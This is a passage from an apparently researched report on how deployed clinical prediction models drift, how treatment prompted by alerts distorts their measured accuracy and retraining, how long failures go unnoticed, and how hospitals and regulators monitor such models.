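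The laboratories changed kits at a single point, but the distribution of LDH values shifted gradually over the next 18 months. This is probably because the model uses each patient's latest result, so a patient's input changed only after their next blood test. Comparing the weeks just before and after the switch would have shown little of the eventual shift.

To estimate the effect, the team ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, the predicted risk was off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues, who report the case, warn that small shifts of this kind could lead to clinically meaningful errors. The errors in this model appear too small for that, although a shift in a more influential input could have done more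 harm. The simulation compared only the scores, so it doesn't show how much accuracy changed.

Since 2018, a model at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has estimated which inpatients need palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms in serious illness. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, noticed a gradual fall in the count of troponin tests, which detect heart damage. Staff were using a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data, so the model did not count tests recorded under it. The team linked the new code to the existing input and logged the fix in July 2021. The fault resembles the change of item numbers in Boston, but it affected one of the model's 126 inputs.

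Most of the other problems at Mayo were brief. The log has 14 entries between August 2019 and May 2023, but the team compiled it from old emails and may have missed some. The entries include a server reboot that nobody had told the team about, an expired certificate, and a restructured table of diagnosis codes that broke one of the model's queries. The database that feeds the model also stopped responding every night while it updated. On January 5, 2022, the update ran late and caused errors in the morning scores.

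Staff resolved most of these problems the same day, and a few hours of missing or outdated scores would barely change a monthly AUROC. The team tracked inputs and scores but not outcomes, so the effect on accuracy is unknown here too.

### Losses that come and go

Schedulers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use an Epic model to predict which patients will miss an appointment, and the model was less accurate in bad weather. MedLog recorded almost three million of its predictions between May and December 2025, and the overall AUROC was 0.646. During heat waves, severe thunderstorms, flash floods and winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and AUROC fell by up to 0.084 in the worst type of event. Past behaviour is presumably less useful for predicting attendance in such weather.

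In the logs, the model also persistently underestimated no-shows for evening appointments, predicting a rate of 32% when the actual rate was 59%. These appointments made up only 0.07% of predictions, so the error had almost no effect on the overall figures. Many of them were women's health visits, which were much less common at other times of day.

Shifts in a model's inputs can also reverse. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) describes a hospital model whose lactate and albumin inputs differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023. The paper attributes the difference to COVID-19.

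MedLog's other two pilots provide little evidence about decay. In Ho Chi Minh City, 15 tetanus patients wore a sensor, and a model used its readings to estimate severity. Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered, perhaps because most of the training data ended around the fifth day in hospital. In San Diego, a language model extracted answers from patients' notes for reports on sepsis care. Its repeated answers to the same question agreed 95% of the time, with no sign of a shift over three months, but this agreement doesn't show that the answers were correct.

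### Models that stayed stable

Not every live model got worse. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will find bacteria. It ran silently at Amsterdam's university hospitals from October 2021 to September 2022 and scored 3,035 visits. Its average AUROC was 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range from earlier tests. Monthly values stayed within the limits expected from ordinary variation, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data.

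The study could have missed a decline like System A's. The hospitals had about 34 positive cultures a month, which gives each monthly AUROC a margin of error of about ±0.10. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and a fall of 0.04 would not have stood out from that variation. System A, by contrast, made more than 50,000 predictions a month.

Schinkel and colleagues also took an average Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration, but predicting the average risk of 13.4% for every patient would have scored 0.116. In the tooth-loss replay, the Brier score improved while overprediction grew.

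Still, this model could plausibly be more stable than Kopanitsa's because Schinkel and colleagues evaluated the last score of each emergency visit, when most readings and laboratory results had probably arrived. The model also gave no score until it had at least 20% of the vital signs and 20% of the laboratory results it needed.

The veterans' risk score provides stronger evidence of stability because its sample is large enough to leave little room for chance. In the figures from Kolla and colleagues, PPV was steady for the scores of 2016 to 2018. Sensitivity was 48% for both the 2016 and the 2020 scores, so the model still identified about the same share of patients who were hospitalized or died, even after PPV had fallen. But the scores up to 2018 amount to a retrospective test, since the model was not yet in use. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model also showed no drift at Mass General Brigham,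 although that run lasted less than six months.

Small samples can also trigger a warning when there is no lasting problem. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. The difference for circulatory failure jumped to 0.31 in early February 2026, briefly crossing the warning limit. They attribute the jump to the small number of patients in each period.

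### Long follow-up without a starting point

Two other long follow-ups can't separate decay from a validation gap. From May 2021 to December 2023, a model at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) estimated surgical patients' risk of dying in hospital. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.925 for the original version.

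The live model differed from the original. The team had cut its inputs from 58 to 32 because the live data system had limited capacity and some information, such as the procedure code, was available only after surgery. They also used it only for inpatients at the larger hospital, while the original test had included outpatients. Including outpatients tends to raise AUROC. Either change could explain the lower AUROC without any decay.

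Mount Sinai's model for detecting malnutrition had a much larger calibration error. Liou, Scott and colleagues compared its predictions with dietitians' assessments of 49,652 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022 (*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, 2024). The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration intercept was −1.17 and its slope 1.37. If the intercept and slope come from the same fitted line, as the results after recalibration suggest, patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 24%. The model overestimated risk for both sexes, and more so for women.

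Liou and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed since the model was developed. But they report no calibration figures from launch, so the model may have overestimated risk from the start. The slope above 1 also differs from those of Kopanitsa's systems, which all fell below 1.

Recalibration corrected most of the error. Among 17,278 patients admitted from January to September 2023, the adjusted model had an intercept of −0.07 and a slope of 0.88. But sensitivity fell from 75% to 35%, because the predicted risks were lower and the team had apparently left the threshold unchanged. Lowering the threshold would have restored the earlier sensitivity, but also the earlier number of false alarms.

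## How acting on predictions distorts the measured accuracy

Staff act on the scores of most deployed models, and when their treatment prevents an event, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the more effective a model and the resulting treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade.

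### Prevented events counted as false alarms

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate under usual care. A model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100, and treatment then prevents half of the 60 deteriorations. The records show 70 deteriorations, 30 of them in flagged patients.

| Measure | Under usual care | After staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 60/150 = 40% | 30/150 = 20% |
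| Sensitivity | 60/100 = 60% | 30/70 = 43% |
| Specificity | 810/900 = 90% | 810/930 = 87% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 810/850 = 95% | 810/850 = 95% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. Its calibration also appears to worsen. If it predicted a 40% risk for every flagged patient and a 4.7% risk for everyone else, and both were correct under usual care, its calibration slope would fall from 1 to about 0.62.

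Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe a more extreme case, which they first published in 2025 with Karandeep Singh. They took a hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86, relabelled as treated some of the patients it had flagged but staff had not treated, and then erased some of those patients' adverse outcomes. As the share treated and the success rate of treatment both approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell to 0.24, although the scores never changed. It fell below 0.5 because the remaining events were mostly in patients with low scores. The 0.24 is a limit, because no real treatment works every time.

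The same distortion can hide real decay. Suppose the model in the table gets worse, so that only 45 of its 150 alerts are for patients who would deteriorate without intervention, and nurses stop responding because they are tired of false alarms. All 45 patients then deteriorate, so the measured PPV is 30%, up from 20% when the model was better and staff were acting on its alerts.

Prevention should lower both the overall event rate and the measured sensitivity, since all the prevented events come from flagged patients. If prevention had caused the entire fall in hospitalizations and deaths among the US veterans, sensitivity would have dropped from 48% to about 34%, but it did not change. Prevention is also an unlikely explanation for the worsening calibration of Kopanitsa's System A, because the event rate hardly moved, unless alerts also led staff to send more patients to intensive care,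 the outcome the model predicted.

### Alerts that create their own confirmation

Some alerts make a model look more accurate than it is. When Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, they counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. That patient is then counted as having sepsis, and the alert as correct. If this happened to 20 of the 90 false alarms in the worked example, and treatment prevented no cases of sepsis, PPV would rise from 40% to 53% and sensitivity from 60% to 67%.

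Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis was about as common after the launch of version 2 as before it, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1 with the same workflow. The steady sepsis rate is fairly good evidence that version 2 added few new labels. But version 1 was presumably already prompting cultures and antibiotics, so comparing the periods before and after the launch can't reveal a distortion that both versions share. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

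A model can also help cause the event it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and the hospital now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. More of them die within six months, which raises the model's AUROC.

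Acting on a model's predictions can raise its AUROC even when the treatment harms patients. This has been proved for a simplified setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose a hospital that treated no one starts treating high-risk patients. If the treatment works, their risk moves closer to that of low-risk patients, and AUROC falls. If it harms them, the gap widens and AUROC rises. But if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients, a rise in AUROC means that low-risk patients are better off without the treatment.

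In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Whether AUROC rises or falls is still a weak guide to a policy's effect in a real hospital, because hospitals have usually treated some patients and not others, and their patients change over time.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has not improved treatment decisions. Either staff treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care has changed. In the worked example, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate would stay at 40% only if the alerts had prevented nothing. This conclusion holds only if nothing else changes, since an influx of sicker patients could offset a real benefit and keep calibration steady. It also doesn't apply to models with other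 purposes, such as the bed forecasts in Perth, which can help managers without changing who needs admission.

### What retraining learns from altered records

A model retrained on the records in the worked example would estimate a 20% risk of deterioration for patients like the 150 flagged earlier. With an alert threshold of 25%, it would not flag them. If staff then went back to usual care, 60 of 150 such patients would deteriorate instead of 30. The 20% estimate is right for patients whom staff treat in response to an alert, but a nurse deciding whether to act needs to know the risk without that response, which is 40%.

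#### When treatment prevents deaths

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated repeated retraining with intensive-care records. For their main test, they trained a model on the Boston hospital's records to predict death. They then simulated its use in the next period by taking a fixed share of the deaths it had correctly predicted and recording those patients as survivors. They retrained the model on the altered records, reset its threshold to give 90% sensitivity, and repeated the process.

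Even when only 5% of correctly predicted deaths became survivals, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, compared with a model retrained on unaltered records. This raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a 39% loss.

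The loss is large for so few changed labels, but Vaid and colleagues didn't only model prevention. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly left unflagged died because staff neglected them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and that the model flags 90 of them and leaves half of the 900 survivors unflagged. Prevention then removes four or five deaths from the records, and neglect adds about as many. The added deaths are in patients with low scores, so catching 90% of deaths may require a much lower threshold. Vaid and colleagues conclude that retraining can impair a model even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect, so those figures don't show how much of the loss comes from successful treatment.

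Using one model can also affect the training of another. In a second simulation, with Mount Sinai records, staff used a model that predicts kidney injury before the team trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first model's alerts prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, the training data contained 18 fewer of these deaths. When they prevented 50%, it contained 185 fewer. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 in the worst case, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 with 5% of the injuries prevented and to 0.54 with 50% prevented.

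Vaid and colleagues also simulated two models running at once. When staff treat a patient because of one model's alert, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's latest prediction may no longer apply. When staff acted on 75% of correct alerts, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. Most of this fall occurred because the measure excludes invalid predictions, which made up 25% of the total for kidney injury and 30% for death. Because a doctor could act on an outdated score, the team recommends recalculating all of a patient's scores after any change in treatment.

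#### When false alarms come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, made the opposite assumption about outcomes. If a model wrongly predicts death and the doctor trusts it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment and die. The team simulated this using 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. Each time the model flagged a survivor and the simulated doctor trusted it, the team changed that patient's label to death.

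With the original labels, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and then frozen, but with the altered labels the frozen model did better. In another test, a logistic regression's AUROC stayed stable through repeated updates while its false-positive rate kept rising from an initial 20%. The rate rose even though the researchers reset the threshold after each update to keep it at 20%, because many earlier false alarms counted as correct in the altered records.

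Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case, and false positives rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less often. Retraining only on the latest year's data was among the worst options, because the model had already influenced all of those labels. Nestor and colleagues had found recent data useful after the Boston software change, so the better choice depends on whether the main problem is outdated records or records the model has altered.

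In this simulation, leaving all flagged patients out of later training data worked nearly as well as removing only the wrong labels. But such fixes did not restore specificity in Vaid and colleagues' retraining simulation. One likely reason is that neglect changes the labels of unflagged patients, who stay in the training data. Leaving out flagged patients also removes most of the events from which a good model could learn.

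*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) estimated this effect for CHARTwatch, a live early-warning system for patient deterioration, using clinicians' perceptions and actions. AUROC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, compared with a fall of nearly 10% in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues. But the losses add up, so five retrainings at just under 2% each could lower AUROC by about as much.

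### Withholding some alerts

A hospital can measure the undistorted accuracy of a live model by withholding alerts for a random sample of patients while still recording their scores, but this can harm those patients. In the worked example, measuring PPV to within five percentage points would mean withholding about 370 alerts. Since one alert in five there prevents a deterioration, about 74 more patients would deteriorate. Measuring PPV to within ten points would mean withholding about 92 alerts, and about 18 more patients would deteriorate.

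Ansari and colleagues object that once alerts are part of standard care, withholding them could put patients at risk or unfairly give them less attention. The objection is weaker where nobody has shown that the alerts help, as is often the case at launch. If the alerts don't help, withholding them harms no one, but there are also no prevented events to correct for.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures whether the model helps patients, which accuracy alone can't show. If the model also runs silently for the caregivers without access, the hospital gets an undistorted measure of accuracy too. Tracking patient outcomes after launch is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail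 to improve because doctors ignore a good model, or may improve because of the season.

### Correcting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the missing events instead of withholding alerts. They first estimate how much the model changed the overall event rate:

effect of model = (effect of treatment × share treated) after launch − (effect of treatment × share treated) before launch

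The effect of treatment is the average change in risk among treated patients. They then correct the measured PPV:

corrected PPV = measured PPV − (effect of model / share flagged)

Suppose that staff in the worked example treated 8% of patients before launch and 20% afterwards, and that treatment lowered a treated patient's risk by 25 percentage points. The model's effect on the event rate is then (−25 × 0.20) − (−25 × 0.08), or −3 points, which matches the fall from 10% to 7%. The model flags 15% of patients, so the corrected PPV is 20% + 3/15, or 40%. Similar formulas recover the sensitivity of 60% and the specificity of 90%.

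Estimating the effect of treatment is difficult because doctors often treat the patients who look sickest to them, partly for reasons that aren't in the EHR. These patients do worse on average, which can make the treatment look less effective than it is. The hospital can't prove from its records that it has accounted for all of these reasons. If it estimated a benefit of 15 points instead of 25, the corrected PPV would be 32%. The resulting error in PPV is larger when alerts lead to many additional treatments, and close to zero when staff can't treat more patients than before, for example because intensive care is already full.

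Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients under 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of treated patients rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios. But in every scenario, the clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see when deciding whom to treat. The simulation therefore confirms the formulas but does not test this assumption, which is the one most likely to fail in a hospital.

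The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it does not suit models such as Epic's, which keep updating each patient's score. It assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. If so, the share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, and a hospital could track it using ordinary records. If staff give less attention to patients without an alert, as Vaid and colleagues simulated, the assumption fails and this measure is distorted too.

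Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatments as inputs in prognostic models, but Ansari and colleagues warn that an ordinary model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk, because sicker patients receive more of it. An alert that prompts treatment would then raise the patient's predicted risk while the real risk fell. *Making predictions under interventions* criticizes a related shortcut, in which a doctor enters the values expected after treatment, such as a lower blood pressure, and takes the new score as the patient's risk if treated.

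*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* favors models that predict a patient's risk under a specified treatment plan. These could estimate the risk without treatment, which staff need to know when deciding whether to act. They work best with data from randomized trials. With ordinary hospital records, they depend on the same untestable assumption as the correction by Ansari and colleagues.

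Kamran and colleagues evaluated version 1 of Epic's sepsis model by counting only scores from before treatment. This prevents the model from getting credit for what a doctor already suspects, but events prevented by acting on a prediction are still missing from the data.

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when staff act on a prediction, which would show which outcomes the model may have influenced. MedLog can store these records, but they don't show what staff would have done without the alert. For this reason, the Bern pilot could not establish whether alarms prompted extra lactate tests.

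## How long failures went unnoticed and who was checking

A hospital can correct for treatment effects, or for anything else, only if someone is comparing its model's predictions with outcomes. When nobody does, a fault can persist for years. The delay before anyone acts on a fault has three parts:

total delay = (start until data could reveal it) + (from then until someone finds it) + (discovery until action)

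The first two parts make up the detection lag. The first part depends on the label delay and how fast events accumulate. The second depends on whether anyone is checking, and the third depends on whether the person who finds the fault has the authority to act.

A month or two of scores and outcomes would have been enough to show that Epic's sepsis model was underperforming at Michigan. The 2021 study included more than 230 sepsis cases a month, enough to measure a monthly AUROC to within about 0.04, and the model's shortfall was at least three times that. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 4% would need 15 months to collect even 100 cases.

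EuroSCORE's overprediction was also easier to detect across many operations. The British registry recorded roughly 2,400 heart operations a month. At the 2001 rates, EuroSCORE would have predicted about 134 deaths a month against 98 actual deaths, a gap too wide to be chance. A single unit doing 500 operations a year would have had about 20 deaths against a prediction of 28, and would have needed around two years of data to rule out chance.

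The delay in getting outcomes mattered more for the Pennsylvania cancer model, which predicted death within 180 days. Outcomes for patients seen in June 2020 were not complete until December, so a team waiting for them would have discovered the failure only after the share of high-risk visits had mostly recovered.

### The dated cases

The table covers only models in live use, because detection lag doesn't apply to replays of models that nobody used. Where the date of discovery is unknown, the table gives the latest possible date.

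| Case | Start | Discovery | Means of discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE, British heart surgery | By 2001 | Unknown, by 2012 | Comparison with recorded deaths | Revised model, 2012 |
| Epic version 1, Michigan | By December 2018 | Unknown, published 2021 | Hospital's own researchers | Version 2 released November 2022 |
| Epic version 1, Houston | December 2022 | Unknown, published 2024 | Researchers' test | Unknown |
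| Epic version 1 alerts, Michigan | First COVID-19 patients, spring 2020 | Unknown, within four weeks | Nurses' complaints | Alerts off, April 2020 |
| Cancer deaths, Pennsylvania | Spring 2020 | Unknown, published 2022 | Researchers' comparison | Unknown |
| US veterans' risk score | Winter of 2019–20 | Unknown, published 2025 | Researchers' comparison | Unknown |
| New laboratory kit, Clalit | March 2023 | Mid-2023 | Monitoring of inputs | Cause traced, date of any live correction unknown |
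| New troponin code, Mayo Clinic | Unknown | Unknown, by July 2021 | Falling count of tests | Code linked, July 2021 |
| Malnutrition, Mount Sinai | Unknown, by 2021 | Unknown, published 2024 | Comparison with dietitians' assessments | Recalibration, tested on 2023 patients |
| Kopanitsa's four systems | First months after launch | Unknown, published 2026 | Monthly measurement | None for 18 to 24 months |

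Only the Clalit case has even approximate dates for both when the failure began and when it was discovered. For most of the others, the publication date sets an upper limit on how long the failure went unnoticed, and staff may have known much earlier. Surgeons, for instance, had probably noticed that EuroSCORE overestimated the risk of death long before its replacement appeared.

Some dates are missing, but the delays differ so much that this hardly affects the comparison. EuroSCORE had been overpredicting deaths for at least 11 years when the revised model came out. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had been on the market for about three years when the Michigan study appeared. At Clalit, the lag was a few months. The surge of sepsis alerts at Michigan lasted less than four weeks before the hospital turned the alerts off.

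Whether a model gave too many alerts or too few explains much of the difference in how long failures went unnoticed. In April 2020 nurses had far more alerts to answer than a month earlier, and they complained. When version 1 missed two thirds of sepsis cases in 2018–2019, nothing alerted staff to the missed cases, and they had no better period to compare it with because the model had performed that way from the start. The Pennsylvania model also failed by not prompting clinicians to talk with some dying patients, which gave the clinicians no visible error to complain about.

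Clalit found its problem quickly because it monitored the model's inputs, which can be checked before outcomes are known. The model predicts admission within a year, so complete outcomes for the patients scored in March 2023 were not available until March 2024.

Hospitals did not always act after a failure was discovered. Houston's hospitals switched on version 1 of Epic's model in December 2022, more than a year after the Michigan results and a month after Epic released version 2. Some organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, about four years after the Michigan results, although some of them may have tested it locally and found it good enough.

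The table omits undetected failures. These are likely to be the ones with few obvious signs, and their detection lags are still growing, so an average of the known lags would underestimate how long such failures go unnoticed. The table also omits most brief faults, because few hospitals publish logs like Mayo's. Nearly all the cases come from large health systems with research staff, which are probably the most likely to detect a failure.

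### What hospitals report about their own checks

In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which 2,425 hospitals answered, according to the University of Minnesota. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

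Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. But Nong and colleagues found that 79% of the hospitals with models got them from their EHR vendor, so the hospitals that know least about how a model works are often the ones that don't test it.

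*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis, adds the following year's survey and a question about checks after launch. It separates hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few. The percentages include only hospitals that use predictive models.

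| Check | All or most models, 2023 | At least some, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some, 2024 | Respondent didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The figures from Nong and colleagues are close to those in the first column, so they probably count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. If so, somewhat more hospitals did some testing in 2023 than the headline figure of 61% suggests, since another 17% tested a few of their models.

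Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no checks after launch, but 18%, shown in the last column, did not know. The 18% is more worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, a nurse who suspects a fault may not know whom to tell.

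*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a separate analysis of the same surveys, reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after launch. The breakdown by Chang and colleagues shows that 58% monitored all or most of their models and about another 20% monitored some. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites the 58.1% figure as evidence of systemic failure, but that figure leaves out the hospitals that monitored only some models.

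All these numbers may overstate how closely hospitals check their models. They are self-reported, and about half the hospitals contacted in 2024 did not respond. The researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals that neglect their models may be less willing to answer a survey about them. The survey also asked about "evaluation or monitoring" together, so a hospital that tested a model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as one that measures accuracy every week.

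*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), a follow-up using the 2025 survey, covers adoption but not testing. It found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models. These hospitals reported an average of about five of the seven kinds of use listed, from inpatient risk to billing, so many have several models to check.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 deployment studies, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. The post gives no title or authors for the review. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once software goes live, but the finding doesn't establish this, because researchers writing up a launch may not have described what came afterwards.

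### What the regulatory record contains

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 9% of the AI-based tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) register of authorized medical devices have a plan for surveillance after launch. The figure comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who counted devices whose FDA documents contained a prospective study for this purpose. It probably understates the share of devices that manufacturers monitor, because they can do so without putting such a study in those documents. Outsiders have no such study to consult in the FDA documents for the other 91%.

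Manufacturers must file adverse-event reports for deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594. Two reports were classified as deaths, and in both the caller did not attribute the death to the device.

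About a third of the reports had no date for the event, and none gave a location, so researchers could not use them to work out how long faults had lasted or whether they were concentrated at one hospital. Babic and colleagues also point out that the form's categories suit broken hardware but not changes in the patients or in the relation between inputs and outcome.

Better forms would solve only part of the problem, because decay can be seen only across many predictions. During the pandemic, the Pennsylvania model missed about 58 of every 100 patients who died, but it would have missed 41 of them anyway. Nobody looking at a single patient could tell whether that patient was one of the extra 17, so a doctor would have no particular event to report.

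Low counts of reported failures are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both below the rates for other devices cleared in the same way. The AI devices may be safer, or their failures may go unnoticed more often. Trials offer little help in telling which, because *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found only 34 devices with a registered prospective trial.

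### Why many hospital models fall outside device review

Most of the models in the table above would not appear in these records. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One is administrative software, which includes models for billing or scheduling, such as Mount Sinai's predictor of missed appointments. According to Chang and colleagues, billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses between 2023 and 2024.

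The law also excludes decision support for clinicians if it does not analyze images or signals and if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A short equation with visible inputs fits this description well, more so than a model that combines dozens of inputs into one score, though much depends on how the FDA reads the law. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis counts as a device. By then, version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was already in hundreds of hospitals. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some other kinds of decision support.

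Models that hospitals build themselves rarely go through review either, because they aren't sold. In 2024, half of the hospitals with predictive models used at least one they had built themselves.

### Rules on monitoring in late 2026

The FDA mostly recommends, rather than requires, monitoring for AI devices that need authorization. Its January 2025 guidance on managing these devices throughout their life cycle is a nonbinding draft, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The agency has since asked the public how to measure performance in real use, including data drift. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers want to rely on their existing quality systems. The endoscope maker Olympus took the same view, though it called the agency's focus timely and essential.

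Those systems include complaint handling, audits of faulty products and surveillance after launch. They would probably catch a failure like the surge of alerts at Michigan. But complaints are a poor way to find missed cases, so such a system would need to measure accuracy regularly to catch a failure like Pennsylvania's.

A manufacturer that discovers drift may need a new FDA application before it can retrain the model, which gives it less reason to look for drift. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the manufacturer agree on certain updates with the FDA in advance. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan, as RAPS reports.

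US health-IT rules cover some of the models that device review does not. Since January 2025, vendors of certified EHR software have had to give customers information about each predictive model they supply, including how they tested it and how they plan to keep it valid. In December 2025, the federal office responsible proposed removing this requirement. Even with the requirement, no one has to measure a model's accuracy at each hospital that uses it.

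European law formally requires more. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for every device, and it generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class. The EU's AI Act also requires both the makers of high-risk AI systems and the organizations using them, such as hospitals, to monitor how the systems operate. The Act's requirements for medical devices were not yet in force in late 2026. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

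### Reasons for not checking

Monitoring is difficult partly because outcome labels are, according to Dolin and colleagues, often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. They call current monitoring "manual, sporadic, and reactive". At an event rate of 2%, measuring a model's performance once requires labels for 5,000 to 10,000 patients. If a nurse needed ten minutes to read each chart, the labelling would take about 830 to 1,670 hours, and the hospital might have five or more models.

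Software can assign labels from billing codes or laboratory results at little cost, but Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes are noisy and can themselves drift. People may also disagree about the definitions behind them, as Epic and the Michigan researchers did about what counted as sepsis. If a model performs poorly against such labels, the hospital can't be sure whether the model or the labels are at fault.

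Vendor secrecy adds to the cost of testing. Outsiders could not easily check Epic's version 1, and a hospital that tested it didn't have to share the results, so each hospital had to pay for its own test or trust the vendor. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) cautions that vendors' figures may be a poor guide to local calibration. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Houston's hospitals launched version 1 after the Michigan results were public.

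Responsibility is often unclear as well. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating models. Two thirds named a dedicated committee, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. This works if each group has its own task, but otherwise each can assume that another is checking. The survey did not ask how the groups divide the work.

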